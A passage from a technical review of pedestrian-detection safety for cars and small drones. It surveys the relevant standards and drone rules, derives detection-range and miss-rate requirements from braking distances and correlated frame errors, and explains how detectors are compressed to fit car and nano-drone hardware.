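ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns systems that work exactly as their developers built them and still aren't good enough. Uber's software in Tempe is an example, because it discarded the woman's earlier positions by design. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, fix the ones they find, and then gather evidence that few unknown ones remain. The last step is the hardest because rare conditions seldom appear in driving records.

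ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. The committee writes in the introduction that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the product or the process that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because the applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Instead, the developer builds a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that one particular system is safe.

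In rough outline, work on a pedestrian detector would start with a hazard analysis of the whole car, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to the two older standards. The developer would then derive safety requirements for the network, which includes defining the range of inputs it must handle, limiting the errors it may make, and choosing metrics and thresholds. The data set has its own life cycle of requirements, design, checks and maintenance. If the hazard analysis showed that missing road workers was a serious risk, for example, the developer could require a minimum number of images of people in reflective workwear, in darkness and at several distances.

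The developer then tests both the network alone and the larger system that contains it, in simulation and on real roads or tracks. After launch, the developer collects field data, periodically reassesses the safety argument, and repeats the validation and approval after retraining. Waymo's repeated fixes to how its cars respond to stopped school buses show why repeating the validation and approval matters. The document also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so it would cover the second network in SMIRK, which flags unfamiliar images.

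The developer chooses the numbers at each of these steps. ISO/PAS 8800 lists typical performance metrics in an annex, but the annex is "informative", ISO's term for material that imposes no requirements. The developer therefore has to set and justify figures such as SMIRK's limit on missed frames.

There are good reasons not to write a universal miss rate into a standard. The figure depends on which people the testers count, as Feifel and colleagues found, and a car with radar can use a weaker camera than a car without it. A fixed robustness radius would be worse, since small changes to every pixel have little to do with rain or dark clothing. But without any figure, two carmakers can set very different targets and both follow the standard, and a buyer or regulator who sees only the result can't compare them. This matters less in the conditions that track tests cover, because both cars must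 still stop for the dummy. For rain, crowds and unusual clothing, outsiders depend on the quality of each company's argument.

### Rules for small drones

No drone rule includes a test like the mannequin test. EU Regulation 2019/947 sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. In the open category, the operator needs no authorization, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg and stay below 120 metres, normally in the pilot's sight. In the specific category, the operator usually needs authorization based on a risk assessment. The certified category covers the most dangerous flights, such as those carrying passengers, and has rules similar to those for ordinary aircraft.

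The open category protects people mainly by limiting a drone's weight and how close it may fly to them. A drone of less than 250 grams may fly over individual bystanders, but never over a crowd. A heavier drone, up to 4 kg, may fly in towns if it has the right class marking and stays 30 metres from bystanders, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode. The pilot must keep these distances, and the regulation doesn't require the drone to detect anyone. In "follow-me" mode, where the drone follows a person, it may leave the pilot's sight as long as it stays within 50 metres of the pilot. The minimum distances from bystanders protect people who are not involved in the flight, so they don't apply to a person being followed who has agreed to take part and knows the safety instructions.

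A 27-gram Crazyflie easily qualifies for the lightest group, and indoor flights fall outside the regulation. A nano-drone developer can therefore deploy a person-following network without showing any authority how often it fails. This is reasonable for a drone that could hardly injure anyone, but less so if the developer moves the same network to a heavier drone.

For the specific category, most operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in 2025. The operator first determines a ground risk class from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people living under the route, then assesses the risk of meeting other aircraft. Together these give a level from I to VI, with stricter safety objectives at higher levels. SORA also uses the word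 "robustness", which there combines how much a safety measure helps with how strong the evidence for it is. The operator can often just declare that a measure works at the low level of robustness, but an independent body has to check it at the high level.

Under SORA, the operator can lower the ground risk class by watching the ground and steering away from people, so a good person detector could help. It would not help a nano-drone, because any drone of up to 250 grams and 25 metres per second is already in the lowest class, even above a city.

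Aviation authorities are also writing rules for machine learning itself. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 gives guidance for systems that assist a person or work with one as a team. EASA asks the applicant to define the operational design domain, control the quality of the training data and show that the trained network stays stable under disturbed inputs. The applicant proposes the measures and thresholds. A drone that avoids people without a human able to step in would fall under a higher level of automation, which EASA left for later. In November 2025, EASA began a public consultation on turning this guidance into formal specifications.

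SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been preparing a joint standard called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. The draft covers networks that learn from labeled data before deployment and don't change in flight, which include nearly all person detectors. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it describes a process for developers to follow and the records they must keep.

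US drone rules protect people on the ground mostly by limiting the harm a drone could do if it hit them. Part 107 of the federal aviation rules lets drones of up to 250 grams fly over people if they have no exposed blades that could cut skin. Heavier drones qualify if an impact would transfer no more than a set amount of energy. The pilot must keep the drone in sight unless the operator has a waiver. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a new Part 108 to replace case-by-case waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The manufacturer would declare that the drone meets accepted industry standards. To protect people below, the proposal sets tighter conditions over denser populations and bans flights over open-air gatherings. It requires drones to avoid other aircraft but includes no test for detecting pedestrians.

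### How the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent assessment. High-risk systems must normally meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Almost none of the Act's requirements apply directly to cars and drones, because the Act lists the EU's vehicle and aviation laws in a separate part of an annex. The European Commission must instead take the requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws.

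Carmakers will therefore encounter the AI Act's requirements later, through type-approval rules rather than a separate approval, and drone makers will encounter them through EASA's rules. The 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Those dates have little direct effect on pedestrian detection, because the duties will apply to cars and drones only when the Commission writes them into the sector rules. Even then, somebody will have to decide what the Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness means for a detector.

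| Rule or standard | Object tested or assessed | Evidence demanded | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 (2029; proposed 2031) | Whole car | No contact with a mannequin, by day and in darkness | Dusk, street lighting, rain, clothing, most false braking |
| UN Regulation 152 | Whole car | Impact speed below a limit, in repeated daylight runs | Night, bad weather |
| Euro NCAP 2026 | Whole car | Performance when one test parameter changes | Combinations of changes |
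| ISO 26262 | Electronics and software | Hazard ratings, fault analysis, hardware failure rates | Errors of a network that has no fault |
| ISO 21448 | Intended function | Search for triggering conditions, evidence on unknown ones | Deciding when the search is sufficient |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI system and its data | A safety argument for the particular system | All metrics and thresholds |
| EU drone categories and SORA | Flight operation | Weight and distance limits, or a risk assessment | Whether the drone detects people, and how well |
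| EASA guidance, draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation | Records of data, training and verification | Robustness measures and thresholds |
| US Part 107, proposed Part 108 | Drone and operator | Impact limits, waivers; declared compliance under Part 108 | Detection of people on the ground |
| EU AI Act | Future vehicle and aviation rules | None directly from car or drone makers | Depends on the rules the Commission writes |

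## Turning a braking distance into a detection requirement

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a developer to limit a network's errors but does not specify the numerical limits. For a car that brakes for pedestrians, many of those limits follow from its stopping distance.

### From a hazard to a distance

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, work through the steps for a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The hazard is that the car fails to stop for someone on the crossing, so the requirement on the whole car is that it stops. Next they fix the operational design domain: UK roads, in daylight and varying weather, with people crossing only at the crossing. The top speed is 60 km/h. A stereo camera takes 30 images a second. From this they derive limits for the detector:

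- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify everyone on it or within about a metre of it.
- It may miss a person in at most one frame out of five.
- It must place each person within 50 cm of their true position.
- It must do all this everywhere in the operational design domain, and despite foreseeable faults such as a scratched lens.

The 50 metres is meant to be the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, slowing by about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, though, the car stops in three seconds and 25 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues don't explain the other 25 metres, which would give the software 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h to detect the person and react.

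Feifel and colleagues use a formula that keeps these parts separate:

d = 2 m + 4 m + ⌈v²/(2μg)⌉ + ⌈v·t⌉

The 2 metres is a safety margin, and the 4 metres is the distance from the car's rear axle, where the measurement starts, to its front. The third term is the braking distance at speed v, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and g is gravity (9.81 m/s²). The last term is the distance the car covers during the processing time t. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole metre.

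At 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), with μ = 0.3 and t = 0.4 seconds, the car travels 11.8 metres while braking and 3.3 metres during processing. These round up to 12 and 4 metres, so d is 22 metres. At 50 km/h, the rounded distances are 33 and 6 metres, and d is 45 metres. Increasing the speed by two-thirds roughly doubles the range because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

The result depends heavily on the road surface. A μ of 0.3 describes a slippery road, on which the car can slow by only 2.9 m/s². *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of pedestrian safety, takes 7.72 m/s² from Euro NCAP's test protocol. The same formula then gives these detection ranges:

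| Speed | Euro NCAP value (7.7 m/s²) | Comfortable braking, damp road (5.6 m/s²) | Slippery road (2.9 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 15 m | 17 m | 22 m |
| 50 km/h | 25 m | 30 m | 45 m |
| 60 km/h | 31 m | 38 m | 61 m |

A developer can also start from a detector's range and calculate the highest speed it supports. Without the rounding, a detector that is reliable only out to 30 metres supports about 59 km/h with Euro NCAP's braking, but only 39 km/h on the slippery road. Driving more slowly can therefore make up for a weaker detector. It is also the main remedy where other vehicles hide people until the last moment, as in the Santa Monica collision.

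The person may not be in the road yet when the car reaches this distance. At 50 km/h, the front of the car takes about three seconds to cover the 41 metres to the person's path, and someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 4 metres in that time. The detector therefore has to find people who are still on the pavement, and other software has to predict which of them will step out. Gauerhof and colleagues simplify the prediction by assuming that anyone within a metre of the crossing is about to cross, and they accept that the car will sometimes stop for people who don't.

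### Size, position and delay

Feifel and colleagues calculated that a person 1.7 metres tall, 22 metres away, is about 190 pixels high in their camera's full image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. Height in pixels is inversely proportional to distance, so the same person is about 93 pixels high at 45 metres and 69 at 61 metres. If the car's computer can process only a half-size copy of the image, the person at 45 metres is about 46 pixels high, so the requirement should state the person's height in the image that the network receives.

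People who appear smaller in the image are much harder to detect. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a network on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, and measured its log-average miss rate by the person's height in the image. For people with nothing in front of them, the rate was 8% at 100 to 200 pixels, 20% at 75 to 100 pixels and 47% at 50 to 75 pixels. The two studies used different cameras and networks, so these percentages don't apply exactly, but raising the speed from 30 to 50 km/h on the slippery road would move a person from the 8% group into the 20% group.

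Writing down the range first also showed that JAAD was unsuitable. Most of its pedestrians are very close to the car, so it cannot be used to test whether the network works at 50 metres. It also contains no UK crossings and nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket. Gauerhof and colleagues could not check the one-in-five limit because they had no software to track each person from frame to frame.

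The 50 cm limit on position is easy to meet sideways but hard to meet in depth. At 45 metres, 50 cm to the left or right is about 27 pixels. But if the software estimates distance from a person's height in the image, a one-pixel error at that range changes the estimate by about half a metre. A child would also look like a more distant adult. The car therefore needs another way to measure distance, such as radar or the stereo camera that Gauerhof and colleagues assume.

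The usual benchmark test, an IoU above 0.5, does not check for this. A box with the right width that is almost twice as tall as the person still passes, and a distance estimate based on its height would be just over half the true distance. The benchmark is stricter than the 50 cm limit for sideways errors. If a box is 0.4 times as wide as it is tall, a sideways shift of a third of its width, about 23 cm, lowers the IoU to 0.5.

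Delay also adds to the required detection range, by 1.4 metres for each tenth of a second at 50 km/h. The processing time in the formula therefore has to include any wait for confirmation. *CarlaNCAP* requires a detection in three consecutive frames before the car brakes, to avoid false alarms. Between the first and third frames, the car travels 2.8 metres at 10 frames per second and 0.9 metres at 30. Uber's one-second delay before braking would add 14 metres at the same speed.

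### Which people to count

A developer who has a range requirement can use it to decide which people in a test set matter most, as Feifel and colleagues did with their 44 detectors. They used the per-pixel labels from Cityscapes, the source of the CityPersons images, to separate people hidden mostly by objects (364), by other pedestrians (438) or by some mixture (130) from people in clear view. Those in clear view who are at least 190 pixels high form the near group, and the rest form the background group.

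They also sorted the false boxes into three types. Scale errors are centred on a person but are the wrong size, localization errors overlap a person too little to count as a match, and ghosts are all the rest. A car may still brake correctly when the box around a real pedestrian is the wrong size, but a ghost can make it brake when no one is there.

Each of the four designs combines a pre-trained network with extra layers that locate people. Feifel and colleagues trained each design 11 times from different random starting values and calculated the mean log-average miss rate:

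| Design | Standard benchmark | Near group | Near group, counting only ghosts as false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

FPN-ResNet-50 comes last on the standard benchmark but second in both near-group columns. MDLA-UP-34 drops from second to last when only ghosts count as false positives. BGC-HRNet-w32 leads throughout, but in the last column its 95% confidence interval (1.2 to 2.0%) overlaps heavily with that of FPN-ResNet-50 (1.2 to 2.5%). A developer relying on the standard benchmark would have rejected FPN-ResNet-50 first, although one of its training runs produced the fewest ghosts at the threshold that minimizes near misses.

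That confidence threshold varied greatly even between training runs of the same design, so an engineer has to set it again after each retraining.

The near-group results may be too favourable. Feifel and colleagues used the same validation images to choose the final version of each network, set its threshold and score it. The near group also leaves out people who are largely hidden, such as the child who walks out from behind parked cars in the FMVSS 127 test. The 190-pixel boundary suits only 30 km/h. At 50 km/h it would fall to about 93 pixels, and many people in the background group would become urgent to detect.

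### Misses in successive frames

The detector has several frames in which to detect each person. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* allows it to miss at most 7% of people within 50 metres in any one frame. If misses were independent between frames, a detector at that limit would have a 0.07⁵ chance of missing someone in five consecutive frames, or about 2 in a million.

Published calculations often use this kind of multiplication. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, start with a detector that scores 90.2% and accept a person who appears in at least two of three frames. For independent frames, the score rises to 97.3%. (The 90.2% is an average precision, a benchmark score that combines misses and false boxes, so it isn't really the chance of detecting a person in one frame.)

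Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a fuller version for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the detector to miss a sign altogether in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi runs. The software examines 12 frames and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If misses are independent across frames, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 when the network misses 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

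The method is valuable because it converts an acceptable rate of harm into a figure that an engineer can test. For example, it shows when a network that misses one image in ten would be good enough. But the conclusion depends on misses in different frames being independent, which is doubtful because a network repeats its errors on identical images and consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame because of their jacket, it will probably miss them in the next.

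Suppose that the detector always misses 1% of people because of their clothing, and misses everyone else in 6.06% of frames, independently. Its average miss rate is still 7%, but the chance of missing someone in all five frames is now 1 in 100, about 6,000 times higher. Weaker links between frames matter too. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, mention the beta-binomial model as a way to allow for dependence between sensors. Applied to frames instead, it gives the middle rows of this table:

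| Assumption, with 7% of people missed per frame | Chance of missing a person in all five frames |
|---|---|
| Independent frames | 1.7 in a million |
| Correlation of 0.1 between frames | 3 in 10,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between frames | 1.6 in 100 |
| 1% of people always missed, the rest independently | 1 in 100 |

Averaging over more frames does not help with people the detector always misses. If the network always missed 1% of Pai's signs, the system would fail at least 50 times as often as its target allows, however well it detected the others.

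Track tests show this clustering at the level of the whole car. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu reports tests of 11 cars from model year 2020, each approaching an adult dummy at 40 km/h. One car gave a collision warning in all 18 daytime runs and in none of 11 night runs with low beams. Across all its runs, including those with high beams, it warned exactly half the time. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of a warning, the chance of 11 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 2,000. Another car never warned for a crossing dummy in 19 runs, but usually did for one standing in the road or walking along it. These tests measured warnings, not detections in individual frames, but a fault that lasts through 11 separate runs almost certainly lasts through five frames of one run.

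Persistent errors also appear in recorded sensor data. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) found that a system using camera and lidar missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. They counted any detection more than 2 metres from the true position as a miss, so the system may have detected the vehicle but misplaced it.

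Missed pedestrian detections are often concentrated at long range. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes a typical long approach in which the detector first finds the person 2.5 seconds before the predicted collision. At 50 km/h, that is 35 metres away. By the formula above, a car with Euro NCAP's braking could still stop in time, but one on the slippery road could not.

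Some misses last only one frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies cases where the score drops in one frame but is high in the frames on either side. A tracker can bridge such gaps, but it needs a realistic model of misses. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives an example in which a tracker assigns a vehicle a 99.9% probability of existing, and the detector then misses it three times. If the tracker treats misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, the probability falls to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%. A tracker that wrongly assumes independence may therefore discard a real person.

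Limiting the number of consecutive misses makes more sense than limiting the average miss rate. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The developer can then require that runs this long almost never happen, and check the requirement separately for conditions such as dark clothing, reflective clothing and night. Each approach to a person counts as one trial in this check, however many frames it contains.

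Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, relate detection rates to crashes more directly. They used 181,000 simulated images to measure how often a YOLO11 network recognized a parked car at each distance. From these rates they calculated upper and lower limits on the chance of a safe stop, allowing for sampling error and for changes in the detection rate within each band of distances. In 500 simulated test drives that started 50 metres away at 72 km/h, the car crashed 330 times. It braked only in frames with a detection, so every miss reduced its braking time. The calculated limits included the true crash rate, while a simpler method that used only the average detection rates was wrong every time. However, all the drives involved the same red car, so the result does not cover people whom the network might always miss.

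### The cost of a false alarm

Gauerhof and colleagues set no limit on unnecessary stops, which they left out of their study. Without one, a detector could meet the limit on misses by drawing boxes all over every image.

False alarms are a safety risk because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Si and colleagues understate this risk by treating misses as a matter of safety and false alarms mainly as a matter of passenger comfort. Betschinske and colleagues describe the stricter approach in ISO 21448. In the standard's worked example, an AEB system must not brake by mistake more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The required test distance is calculated in the same way as for injuries in fleet records. Suppose, for illustration, that humans cause one rear-end collision per million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit,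 the car must drive about 3 million kilometres without one false braking. The developer may relax the limit by showing that few false brakings end in a collision. If only one in 20 did, one false braking per 50,000 kilometres would be acceptable and the test would shrink to 150,000 kilometres.

A detector alone falls far short of even the relaxed limit. At 10 images a second and 50 km/h, Feifel and colleagues' best detector, with 0.48 ghosts per image, would produce about 350 ghost boxes per kilometre, or 17 million per 50,000 kilometres. Many would be off the road, and one ghost may last several frames, but radar, tracking and path prediction would still have to reject almost all of them.

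Each of these filters can also reject a real person. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) shows this tradeoff between false alarms and missed collisions in a simulation of objects crossing the car's path. The system braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, missing 24%, and gave false alarms in 799 of 71,497 harmless encounters (1.1%). It limited false alarms partly by waiting for several consecutive urgent frames before braking. A narrow object such as a pedestrian became urgent only when the gap was already small. Even a 1.1% false alarm rate could be too high on a real street. If ordinary traffic resembled the simulated encounters and 10 people a day crossed safely ahead of the car, it would brake unnecessarily about every nine days.

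The number of false detections is a poor measure of the harm they do, because a false object that lasts one frame may have no effect. Kaul and colleagues calculate the speed a car would lose by multiplying the time a false object persists by the average braking it would call for. One false vehicle lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 26 km/h. On one data set, the tracking system AB3DMOT produced fewer false cars than the detector CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total because its false cars lasted longer. The study covers only cars and trucks, and its test for a possible collision ignores lanes, so it overstates how often the car would brake.

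In principle, when the car should brake depends on how much worse it is to miss a person than to brake falsely. If missing a person is 100 times as bad, the car should brake whenever the probability of a person in its path exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. But the developer can't simply set the confidence threshold to 0.01, because a network's confidence score doesn't match the real probability that a detection is right, as Si and colleagues point out. The developer has to measure how often boxes with a given score are correct in the conditions where the car will drive.

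### The same calculation for a drone

The formula also works for a small drone with different constants. Suppose a drone flies at 2 m/s and must stop half a metre from a stationary person. It takes 0.4 seconds to process an image and slows at 2.9 m/s², the same values as for the car on the slippery road. The drone travels 0.8 metres during processing and 0.7 metres while braking, so with the half-metre margin it must detect the person from 2 metres away. Rounding up to whole metres would be too coarse for distances this short.

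Some errors that hardly matter for a car are large for a small drone. PULP-Frontnet's average horizontal error of 0.80 metres is more than the half-metre clearance. The person's movement also matters more. Someone walking towards the drone at 5 km/h covers 1.5 metres before it stops, so the required detection range rises to 3.5 metres.

The main difficulty is now that a nearby person does not fit in the image, rather than that they cover too few pixels. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, a person 1.7 metres tall would be about 118 pixels high at 2 metres. PULP-Frontnet's images are only 96 pixels high, so the detector has to recognize a torso or a pair of legs. Feifel and colleagues class people cut off by the edge of the image as occluded, so a test like their near-group test would leave out many of the people this drone has to avoid.

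A false alarm usually does less harm on a drone than on a car, because nothing normally follows close behind a drone. An unnecessary stop just wastes some battery, so the developer can choose a lower confidence threshold. A drone that follows people is an exception, because a false detection could lead it towards a wall or a bystander.

Processing takes up 40% of the drone's required detection range, compared with 13% for the car at 50 km/h on the slippery road, so the network's speed matters much more for the drone. At the 1.86 frames per second that Marra and colleagues achieved with a bounding-box detector on a Crazyflie, waiting for three consecutive detections would add 2.2 metres and more than double the required range. At PULP-Frontnet's 48 frames per second, waiting for three detections would add 8 centimetres.

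## Fitting the network to a car or drone computer

A developer can use the required detection range and the permitted delay to work out how much computation the network can do per image. This amount depends heavily on the vehicle, because a modern car chip can do more than ten thousand times as many operations per second as a nano-drone's chip.

### Hardware budgets

Nvidia rates Drive Orin, a chip that many carmakers use, at 254 trillion 8-bit operations per second. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) measured speed and energy on a smaller computer from the same family, the Jetson Orin NX, with 16 GB of memory and a 40-watt power setting. If one camera delivers 30 images a second, this computer has 33 milliseconds and 1.3 joules for each image. The 26 people-counting networks in the study used from 0.2 to 184 joules per image, and at 40 watts the one that used the most energy would take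 more than four seconds. A car also has several cameras and other software to run, so the pedestrian detector can use only part of the available time and energy.

According to Niculescu and colleagues, a drone weighing a kilogram or more draws at least 100 watts in flight, and its electronics can use 5 to 15% of that. That is enough to power a small graphics computer. *A Map-free Deep Learning-based Framework for Gate-to-Gate Monocular Visual Navigation* (Scarciglia, Paolillo and Palossi, 2025) lists racing drones whose computers draw 5 to 30 watts. One of them ran its detection network about ten times a second on a 13-watt board.

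On a nano-drone, computing has to use less than about 100 milliwatts, according to Zango and Lan. The usual chip is the GAP8, which has one control core and eight cores for heavy computation. It has 512 kB of main memory and 64 kB of fast working memory, and the circuit board adds 8 MB of slower memory. The GAP8 has no floating-point hardware, so a network has to run in whole numbers.

| | Car-class computer | Drone of about 1 kg | Nano-drone |
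|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Jetson Orin NX | Jetson TX2 | GAP8 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 8 GB | 512 kB on the chip, 8 MB beside it |
| Power for computing | 40 W | 7.5–15 W | about 0.1 W |
| Images per second | 30 (camera rate) | about 10 (on a similar board) | 17–19 |
| Time per image | 33 ms | 100 ms | 52–59 ms |

The nano-drone frame rates are for PULP-Dronet, the navigation network whose whole output can be two bytes. At 18 frames per second, a drone flying at 2 m/s moves 11 centimetres between frames. At 12.8 frames per second, the highest rate in Niculescu and colleagues' flight tests, it moves 16 centimetres.

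Despite the tight power limit, energy per frame matters less than the weight of the extra board. PULP-Dronet uses 3 to 4 millijoules per frame, while the drone's motors draw 7.3 watts, or about 730 millijoules in the tenth of a second that one frame takes at the chip's low-power setting. In a hovering test, *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019) found that carrying and running the board reduced flight time by about 22%. Zango and Lan attribute most of this loss to weight.

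Memory is a harder limit. Suppose a detector has 1.8 million weights. In 32-bit form, each weight takes four bytes, so the network needs 7.2 MB and would nearly fill the external memory. In 8-bit form it needs 1.8 MB, still 3.5 times what the chip can hold, so GAP8 would have to fetch most of the weights from external memory for every image. Even at 2 bits per weight, the network would take 0.45 MB, leaving almost no room on the chip for the image and the intermediate results.

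*Distilling Tiny and Ultra-fast Deep Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation on Nano-UAVs* (Lamberti, Bellone and colleagues, 2024) describes an object detector with this problem. Its weights take up 4.7 MB. It ran at 1.6 frames per second on GAP8, so a drone flying at 2 m/s would move 1.25 metres between frames.

The number of operations is the other limit. YOLOv11n, one of the smallest general-purpose detectors, needs 6.3 billion operations per image, according to *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). PULP-Dronet needs about 82 million. If GAP8 ran both networks at the same number of operations per second, YOLOv11n would take about four seconds per image. A nano-drone developer therefore usually has to start from a much smaller design instead of just compressing a car's detector.

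### How compression works

Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. The engineer chooses a range from α to β for a group of values, such as the weights in one layer, and divides it into equal steps:

ε = (β − α) / (2ᴺ − 1)

Here N is the number of bits and ε is the size of a step. The software rounds each value to the nearest step and clips values outside the range to the nearest end. For a range from −1 to 1, 8 bits give steps of 0.008, and 0.3 becomes 0.302. With 4 bits the steps are 0.133, and 0.3 becomes 0.333.

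Training fixes the weights, so their range is easy to find. The values that pass between layers change with every image, so the engineer estimates their ranges by running sample images through the network, a step called calibration. If accuracy still falls too far, the engineer can imitate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. The first PULP-Dronet needed this for its 16-bit version, but the second lost almost no accuracy when its developers converted it to 8 bits after training.

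Calibration can go badly wrong without warning. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) presents a person detector with only 22,000 weights for small drones. Its average precision was 0.702 in 32-bit form but fell to 0.361 after a standard 8-bit conversion. The conversion software had smoothed the ranges over many batches of images, which made the range for box sizes too narrow and clipped the largest boxes, those around the people closest to the drone. Using the true minimum and maximum instead raised average precision to 0.694.

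Pruning deletes weights that contribute little. The engineer trains the network, ranks its weights or channels (a channel is the output of one filter), removes the lowest-ranked and retrains the rest. Deleting scattered weights saves little time on most chips, which process numbers in regular blocks, so developers of embedded systems usually remove whole channels. Reducing a three-by-three convolution from 64 input and 64 output channels to 32 of each cuts its weights from 36,864 to 9,216.

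Pruning can shrink a detector with little or no loss of accuracy, up to a point. *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025) removed 65 to 70% of the weights from three detectors, and their average precision on KITTI, a set of road scenes, rose by 0.5 to 0.7%. Fewer weights could be removed on COCO, a more varied set of everyday photographs. *A lightweight convolutional neural network for target detection in an edge environment* (2026) reports that a pruning threshold of 0.7 worked, but 0.8 destroyed the structure of some layers and left the network untrainable.

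Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The training program minimises

loss = error against the labels + λ × difference from the teacher's output

where λ sets how much the teacher counts. The teacher's output contains more information than a label, for example that a blurred figure is probably a pedestrian but might be a cyclist. In *A lightweight convolutional neural network for target detection in an edge environment*, distillation made up for the accuracy that pruning had cost. But a student can also copy its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher misses people in reflective workwear, the student probably will too, unless the labels correct it.

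In architecture search, a program tries many network designs with different filter sizes, depths and strides (how far the filter moves at each step), rejects those that exceed the chip's limits and keeps the most accurate. *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) describes search and quantisation as the most practical methods for microcontrollers. Lamberti and colleagues report that one search cut the computation of PULP-Frontnet, the network that tracks a person's position, from 14.7 to 7.4 million multiplications per image, and that the smaller network still performed well in flight.

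Small networks often split each convolution into two steps. The first filters each channel separately, and the second mixes the channels. For the 64-channel layer above, this reduces the number of weights from 36,864 to 4,672.

Finally, deployment software cuts each layer into tiles that fit GAP8's 64 kB working memory. While the cores process one tile, the chip loads the next, so the cores spend less time waiting.

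### PULP-Dronet and its successors

PULP-Dronet's history shows how far a network can shrink before its flying suffers:

| Version | Number format | Memory for weights | Peak frames per second | Power at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULP-Dronet | 16-bit | 640 kB | 18 | 272 mW |
| Version 2 | 8-bit | 320 kB | 19 | 102 mW |
| Version 3 | 8-bit | 51 kB | 34 | 100 mW |
| Tiny version 3 | 8-bit | 2.9 kB | 139 | 100 mW |

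The original version needed almost three times the 100-milliwatt budget to run at 18 frames per second, based on the power figure in *Fully Onboard AI-powered Human-Drone Pose Estimation on Ultra-low Power Autonomous Flying Nano-UAVs* (2021). Version 2 used half the memory and ran up to 1.6 times as fast at the chip's low-power setting, with the same accuracy of about 90%.

Niculescu and colleagues flew version 2 along a 110-metre corridor that had supplied 16% of the training images taken with the drone's own camera. It completed all five runs at an average of 1.72 m/s, four of five at 1.96 m/s and one of five at 2.29 m/s. At high speed the drone tilts forward, so its camera points mostly at the floor. In a corridor outside the training data, at a target speed of only 0.5 m/s, the drone succeeded in all six runs without obstacles, three of six with a person standing in its path and four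 of six with a person moving into its path. On a street, it succeeded in all 12 runs with a person.

*Tiny-PULP-Dronets* (2024) then cut the processing time from 52 to 6.3 milliseconds by narrowing the layers, but Lamberti and colleagues note that nobody had shown in flight that such a small network was accurate enough. They collected 66,000 new images for version 3, each labeled for both steering and collisions, and flew two sizes of the network through a U-shaped corridor with four obstacles. At 0.5 m/s, the larger network succeeded in 80% of runs and the tiny one in all runs. Version 2 always failed at that speed. At 1 m/s, the larger network succeeded in 60% of runs and the tiny one failed.

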